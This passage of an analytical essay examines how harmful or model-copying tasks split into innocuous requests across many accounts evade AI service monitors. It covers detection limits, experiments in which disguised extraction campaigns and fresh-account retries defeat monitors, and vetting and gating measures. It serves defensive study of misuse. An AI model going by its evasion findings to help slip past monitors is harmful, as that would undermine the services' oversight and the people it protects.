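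Performance fell sharply when the designers removed the complete harmful tasks from the training data and kept only the fragments, and also when they replaced the trained model with a larger general-purpose one. The trained model connected the fragments of a task through the goal they served, since general similarity was evidently not enough to group them.

That connection helps only where ordinary users seldom ask for the same things. The harmful tasks came from collections of dangerous requests and the benign ones from collections of everyday instructions, so the two groups differed in subject. If a conservator and a thief ask about display-case glass in the same words, their requests get the same embedding. And if a visitor has already asked when the museum closes and received an answer, the system repeats that decision when the thief asks the same question. This rule protects ordinary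 users from false alarms, but it also lets through any fragment that closely matches an ordinary request. When Sun and colleagues tested versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor on matched requests under strict limits on false alarms, neither blocked any request, harmful or benign.

### A real campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' own software divided the work among many sessions, kept track of the whole operation and combined the results. A handful of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded.

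Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring* describes this work as piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The evidence was plentiful. According to Anthropic's summary, the attackers made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, a pace that human hackers could not match.

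Speed and persistence exposed this campaign, even though its individual tasks looked legitimate. Both resulted from its goal, because breaking into 30 organisations takes a great deal of work. The case can't show how often people split harmful tasks into innocuous requests, or how often this goes unnoticed.

### Copying a model

The most detailed test on real traffic concerns model copying, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a leading model's answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, tested whether a service could detect this when the requests came from many accounts it could not link.

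Khilar starts with a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, some group of benign accounts sends requests with exactly the same distribution as the attackers' requests, independently of everyone else's. A week with an attack then looks just like an ordinary week in which that group is active. If the monitor raises an alarm in a share q of attacked weeks, it must also raise one in a share q of those ordinary weeks. Its false-alarm rate over all ordinary weeks is therefore at least π × q. If the service allows a false-alarm rate of at most α, then q is at most α/π:

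detection rate ≤ α/π.

If α is 1% and a lookalike group appears in 20% of weeks, no monitor can detect more than 5% of attacks. If such a group appears in only 1% of weeks, the ceiling is 100%, so the theorem sets no limit. The rates here are fractions of weeks, not of requests or users.

The limit is higher when the resemblance is imperfect. If the total variation distance between an attacked week and a lookalike week is δ, the monitor can detect at most a fraction α/π + δ of attacks. In the example, a δ of 0.1 raises the limit from 5% to 15%. Garland's limit for essay detectors, where a minority of honest students write much like AI, has the same form.

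To find out how distinctive real groups are, Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each IP address as an account. Khilar developed the monitors on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then fixed their design and ran them once on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 accounts in the week's traffic served as the attackers' accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, and each sent no more than a typical user.

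The monitors summarise how each account's subjects differ from the previous month's traffic and look for a group of accounts that have shifted together. The monitors raise an alarm if the group stands out more than nearly all such groups did in past weeks. The *two-scale test* gives more weight to accounts that have shifted further. *Hollowed selection* considers only whether accounts have shifted in the same direction. *Multi-outlier selection* scores up to 20 possible groups and keeps the highest score. The table gives the share of weeks in which each monitor raised an alarm.

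| Activity in the week | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Copying campaign using a set of maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Ordinary customers running a maths test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign using randomly chosen messages from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Monitors that judged one account at a time caught at most 1% of such maths campaigns in the development weeks, so comparing accounts helped a great deal. But the monitors that compared accounts flagged legitimate customers testing the model just as reliably as they flagged the copying campaign. They detect any group of accounts that have all turned to an unusual subject, for whatever reason. If customers ran such tests often, the service would have to tolerate the false alarms or give up catching the copiers,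 as the α/π limit implies.

When the attackers' requests were random messages from real users, the alarms stopped completely. That fits the theorems, although the requests were not perfectly disguised. Hollowed selection still tended to score those weeks above ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.88, but not by enough to raise an alarm. Khilar suggests that part of this difference comes from how the experiment assembled the attackers' accounts. An account filled with messages from many strangers does not have one person's habits, so it can look unusual even if every request in it came from an ordinary user.

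The successful tests also had an unrealistically high share of attackers, between 14% and 50% of accounts each week. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. Khilar found that at shares of 2.5% or below, every monitor either missed most campaigns or raised too many false alarms.

The two-scale test failed because it selected accounts other than the attackers'. The evidence was still present in simulated populations of up to 10,000 accounts, where the attackers' group scored above the alarm threshold when the test was run on the right accounts. Multi-outlier selection found 93% to 100% of the undisguised campaigns in these populations, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data, which a real service could not do. In practice, the method's false-alarm rate never fell below 5%.

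How much ordinary users coordinate also changes over time. One measure of how closely their accounts moved together was 1.14 times its chance level in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks. A provider would have to measure this in its own logs to know what such a monitor could detect. WildChat contains consumer chats, while a copying campaign would try to resemble paying developers, who may behave quite differently.

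### The cost of removing the traces

The successful monitors are consistent with the theorems. Each worked because the fragments kept some trace of their goal, such as its subject, the program under attack or the amount of work it required, and benign users in the same test seldom showed that trace. TV was therefore well above zero. No monitor could detect an attacker who removed every such trace, so detection in practice depends on how much removing them would hinder the attacker.

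Khilar measured how much evading detection reduces the benefit of model copying by training a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. The model initially scored 3.5% on a school maths test. Answers to 3,000 requests from the easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

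The undetected campaigns did badly because they ran short of requests that were both useful and typical of real users. Ordinary users seldom ask the maths questions that a copier needs, so the number of extra ones that can pass unnoticed grows only with the square root of the traffic. When a small language model rewrote maths problems in the style of real users, a classifier could still tell them from genuine messages with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. A leading model of 2026 would probably do better, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments whose "ordinary" requests were written by language models, as Sun and colleagues' matched requests were.

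The 42% figure comes from one small model, one maths test and two runs of each campaign. On the 400-problem test, undetected campaigns raised the number of correct answers by 4 to 18. Khilar worked alone and published all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed.

An attacker does not always lose anything by making requests look ordinary. The museum thief, for example, can ask what visitors ask. In another of Khilar's tests, a different small model already had the necessary maths skills and needed only to learn the expected form of the answers. It gained about 10 points from 100 requests, and ordinary-looking requests taught it just as well. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look more like harmless questions and made the final answers more accurate. However, the attacker had to send more requests, which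 gives a monitor more evidence if it can link them.

A company with its own customers may also have all the ordinary requests it needs. Khilar cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic, that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Ordinary users wrote those requests, so the requests may have the same distribution as everyone else's. In that case the α/π limit applies and no amount of monitoring will help. Khilar did not simulate such a campaign, and calls this the most important experiment still to do. Forwarding could leave traces of its own, for example if one account mixed several people's conversations.

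## What can a service do when requests do not reveal intent?

A service that cannot tell malicious users from ordinary ones still has to answer or refuse their requests. It can weigh the harm and benefit of answering everyone who makes a certain request, or it can look beyond the requests for information that distinguishes the two groups.

### A rule for refusing

Suppose a share π of the people who make a certain kind of request are malicious. Answering a malicious person adds harm H on average, and answering a benign person provides value V. The service may also have evidence about the person, with likelihood ratio L.

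Among the people who fit the evidence, there are π × L malicious people for every 1 − π benign ones. The service should therefore block them all when

π × L × H > (1 − π) × V.

If thieves and visitors send the same request and the service has no other evidence, L is 1. The decision then depends only on the kind of request, so the service treats everyone who sends it the same way. If one sender in 100,000 is malicious, blocking is worthwhile only if the harm, H, is at least about 100,000 times the benefit to one user, V. Anthropic advises Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm, which fits this rule if H is at least about a million times V.

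The inputs are hard to estimate. A service that doesn't know whether π is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million can't set the threshold for H to within a factor of 100.

Treating everyone alike can also block harmless uses. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all access to its model Claude Fable 5 over export-control concerns. The suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July and applied to every customer, whatever they used the model for.

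### Harm beyond other sources

H should include only the harm that the answer adds to what the thief could do without it, because a refusal can't prevent the rest. Suppose a caterer would pay $5 to learn where the delivery entrance is, and one asker in 100,000 wants to steal a painting worth $20 million. The service should refuse if H is above about $500,000. If it counted the painting's whole value as H, it would refuse this question and probably the one about closing hours too.

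If the museum's website shows the entrance, refusing delays the thief by only a minute, and H is close to zero. If the thief would otherwise have to watch the building for a day, the answer might raise the chance of a successful theft by half a percentage point, which makes H $100,000, and the service should still answer. But if nobody else would reveal the entrance and the answer raises the chance by ten percentage points, H is $2 million and the service should refuse. V also depends on whether the information is available elsewhere, since a caterer who can telephone the museum loses little from a refusal.

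This reasoning has a weakness when several companies use it. If two chatbots both know a fact that is hard to find elsewhere, each company can correctly say that its own answer adds little harm as long as the other keeps answering. Both then answer, even if the world would be better off if both refused.

For a split task, H also depends on what else the service withholds. Once it reliably refuses one necessary fragment, answering the others adds no harm through that plan. The service should therefore refuse the necessary fragment that benign users, taken together, need least. Sun and colleagues' first theorem is about the number of people refused, whereas this rule also accounts for how much each of them needed the answer.

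### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues list several measures that their limits don't cover. Some give the service evidence that it could not compute from its request records, and this evidence can move L away from 1 even when the requests are identical.

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a technical question about museum alarms is malicious, and that the service can check whether someone has an alarm engineer's licence. If 40% of benign askers and 0.1% of malicious ones pass the check, L is 0.0025 for people who pass and about 1.67 for people who fail. Without the check, the service would refuse everyone once H exceeded 999 times V. With it, the service would refuse people who fail once H exceeded 600 times V, but would keep answering people who pass until H reached about 400,000 times V.

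Passing the check is much stronger evidence of benign intent than failing it is of harmful intent, because most benign askers have no licence either. When H is between those two thresholds, 60% of benign askers get no answer.

The simplest credential is proof of identity. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives approved people and organisations more help with cybersecurity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says its checks on individuals include a government ID and customer checks like those used by banks. Knowing who someone is reveals little about their purpose, but it can help a service link that person's requests and makes it easier to hold them responsible later. Applicants give up some privacy. OpenAI also turns away anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

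Payment records can also link accounts, as they did in one of the model-copying campaigns Anthropic traced. But requiring payment excludes people who have no suitable way to pay, and accomplices can use separate cards.

Checking professional authorisation comes closer to checking purpose, because the same test of a computer system can be legitimate work or a crime, depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security workers access to models with fewer restrictions. A company's *red team*, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. This takes time and paperwork, and Anthropic still has to trust the confirmation.

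A service can also consider observed outcomes. For example, a testing firm can support its application to Anthropic with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws, which shows that it has found a flaw. New firms have no such history, and evidence of harm usually appears after the service has answered.

A service that keeps old requests can make better use of evidence that arrives after it has answered them. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that from June 2026 it would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep none. Investigators can't tell from the stored text who pools the answers, but they can search it when a victim reports an attack.

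Business customers had reason to object, since their prompts may contain trade secrets. In September, the company announced an alternative that runs automated monitoring in the customer's own cloud, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. It would analyse some data only when there was substantial evidence of misuse. In early December this option was still not generally available.

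### Why accounts do not count people

Evidence about accounts helps only if the service knows how accounts correspond to people. In 2002, Douceur studied networks where strangers communicate only by messages and no trusted authority vouches for them. In such a network, two strangers can prove directly that they are different people only by doing something one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

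An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pose as 50 participants in any test of computing power that the weakest can pass. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each and create any number of false identities.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network accepts anyone whom ten members vouch for. An attacker with enough resources to create ten false members can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can create many false identities. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

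A sign-up fee for a chatbot has the same weakness as the puzzles. Every honest newcomer has to pay it, so the company must keep it low enough for its poorest legitimate customers, and a richer attacker can pay it many times. At $20 per account, the museum thief needs $60 for three accounts, while the copying campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts would have needed $480,000. The fee is a much better defence against copying a model than against a theft that takes three questions.

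Limiting retries can help more. Sun and colleagues ran a test to confirm that their benchmark could register a working defence. Two monitors within the false-alarm limits let through 0% and 8.75% of attacks on the first attempt, but a single retry raised both figures to nearly 99%. The attackers did best when they used a new account for every request, so a limit on retries per account would not have stopped them. The limit has to apply to each person, which again requires a way to identify people.

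If a chatbot company checks passports, one person can no longer easily pose as three. But three accomplices with genuine passports can still ask one question each and combine the answers. Douceur's results concern one participant posing as many, so they don't cover this kind of collaboration.

### Limiting what an answer enables

The theorems for unlinked accounts assume that once the service releases an answer, the attacker can combine it with others. A service can sometimes avoid releasing the information by doing the task for the user. For example, it could send a caterer's booking to the museum and let the museum's staff direct the van when it arrives. The caterer still makes the delivery, but a thief without an accepted booking learns nothing.

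Anthropic applies this idea to approved companies that serve their own customers. These companies may use Claude to do security work for a customer who receives only finished results that staff have reviewed. They may also apply to offer a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or read its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model freely. Under these limits, customers cannot ask follow-up questions or use the model in ways the company didn't plan for. Each product also needs its own approval, which takes about a week.

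A service can also limit actions with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching other systems. Anthropic requires approved red teams to have controls on their outgoing network traffic, which can keep an agent away from systems it should not access. However, these controls may block connections that legitimate tests need. Sandboxes do little to limit the use of information, since they cannot stop a thief from using the location of a delivery entrance after reading it.

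Developers can build some limits into the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that finds exploitable software flaws and is trained to stay within the scope set by the researchers who use it. This reduces the risk that the model attacks the wrong system by mistake. However, a malicious user can set a false scope, and staying within it does not establish whether the system's owner agreed to the testing.

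A service can also withhold a capability or filter what the model writes. Filtering adds delay because the service must check text before sending it. Sun and colleagues note that blocking a response later cannot take back text the user has already received.

### Vetted access in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI combine these measures by withholding some capabilities from the public and restoring them for customers who pass checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models as the same underlying system. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

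The cybersecurity programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
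| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The red-team tier also requires staff background checks and the use of devices that the organisation controls. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Reviews for this tier were taking longer than two weeks because of demand. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

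OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue and a Red tier. Blue reduces refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red reduces them on Astra. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs Red access, separate approval for the model and a network address on OpenAI's approved list. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers because in the wrong hands it could greatly increase cyberattacks.

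Both companies warn that approved users may still be refused help with legitimate work. After making a mistake in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot explain the checks behind a rejection or override the decision.

### What credentials leave open

A credential can establish who someone is, where they work and what they have done before, but not why they are making a particular request. If two approved testers send the same request, one to help a client and the other to rob that client, L is again 1 within the approved group. π is lower in that group, but H may be higher because approved users get help that others don't. If vetting makes malicious users 400 times rarer and the extra help makes each one 400 times more harmful, the case for refusing is about as strong as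 before.

Background checks may exclude people with a record of misconduct, but not an insider who has never done anything wrong and now intends to. Anthropic limits the red-team tier to members of the team named in the application, and both companies continue some monitoring after approval. These measures reduce opportunities for misuse and make it easier to find the person responsible, but the monitoring still relies on requests that an honest colleague could also have sent.

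Stolen accounts also weaken the evidence. In the alarm example, if stolen licences let 4% of malicious askers pass the check instead of 0.1%, the threshold for refusing licensed people falls from about 400,000 times V to about 10,000 times V. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy, and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone. A thief who has only the password cannot sign in, but the owner could still lend someone the key or leave a signed-in computer unattended.

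Anthropic requires organisations to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Someone can easily ask three questions within a week, so the stricter rule matters for short tasks.

The credential may also belong to an organisation rather than the person typing. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for organisations using its API did not verify individual users. OpenAI has since added checks on individuals who apply alone. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval still gives every user in the organisation access.

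A more basic gap is that vetting protects only the requests that the company puts behind the gate, and a split task may not need any of them. The museum thief doesn't need Mythos to learn when a museum closes. Vetting can stop a split task only if the service puts at least one necessary fragment behind the gate. Suppose the thief and nine caterers ask about the delivery entrance, and four of the caterers have a credential. If the thief has none, the service can refuse the thief by refusing five caterers instead of all nine. That is an improvement, but those five caterers may reasonably object to having to prove their identity to find an entrance.

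### Broad access or tighter gates

The case for broad access is strongest where defenders and attackers need the same help. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in system code takes the same reasoning as writing a program to exploit it. V can then be very large, because one person who fixes a flaw protects everyone who uses the software. O’Shei notes that an automated OpenAI system found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

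O'Shei accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber gives large companies a useful head start, but objects that those companies depend on free software whose maintainers cannot afford compliance contracts and may face attackers with similar tools. Security companies quoted in SecurityBrief similarly argue that criminals using AI do not face the restrictions that defenders do. One of them uses Anthropic's programme in its own business, so it has a commercial interest in wider access. The argument is still sound wherever criminals have an equivalent model, because H is then small and the gate mainly delays defenders.

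Supporters of tighter restrictions can reply that access need not depend on wealth. Anthropic admits individual researchers and volunteer maintainers who have a paid plan to its lowest tier, usually within days. OpenAI has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Applicants must still prove who they are, and the companies still decide who counts as a defender.

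They can also reply that a restriction need not last long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use such a model, but released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. Even a short delay can prevent harm permanently if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers find them.

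That argument works well for software but poorly for most innocuous fragments. A museum can't patch its closing time, so a three-month delay would give it no lasting protection from a thief willing to wait. For such questions, π and H would have to be unusually high to justify requiring identification from everyone who asks, so it is usually better to answer and rely on the museum's locks. Gating makes more sense for a capability that few unverified people need, that attackers can't easily get elsewhere, and that defenders can use to stop the attack from working.
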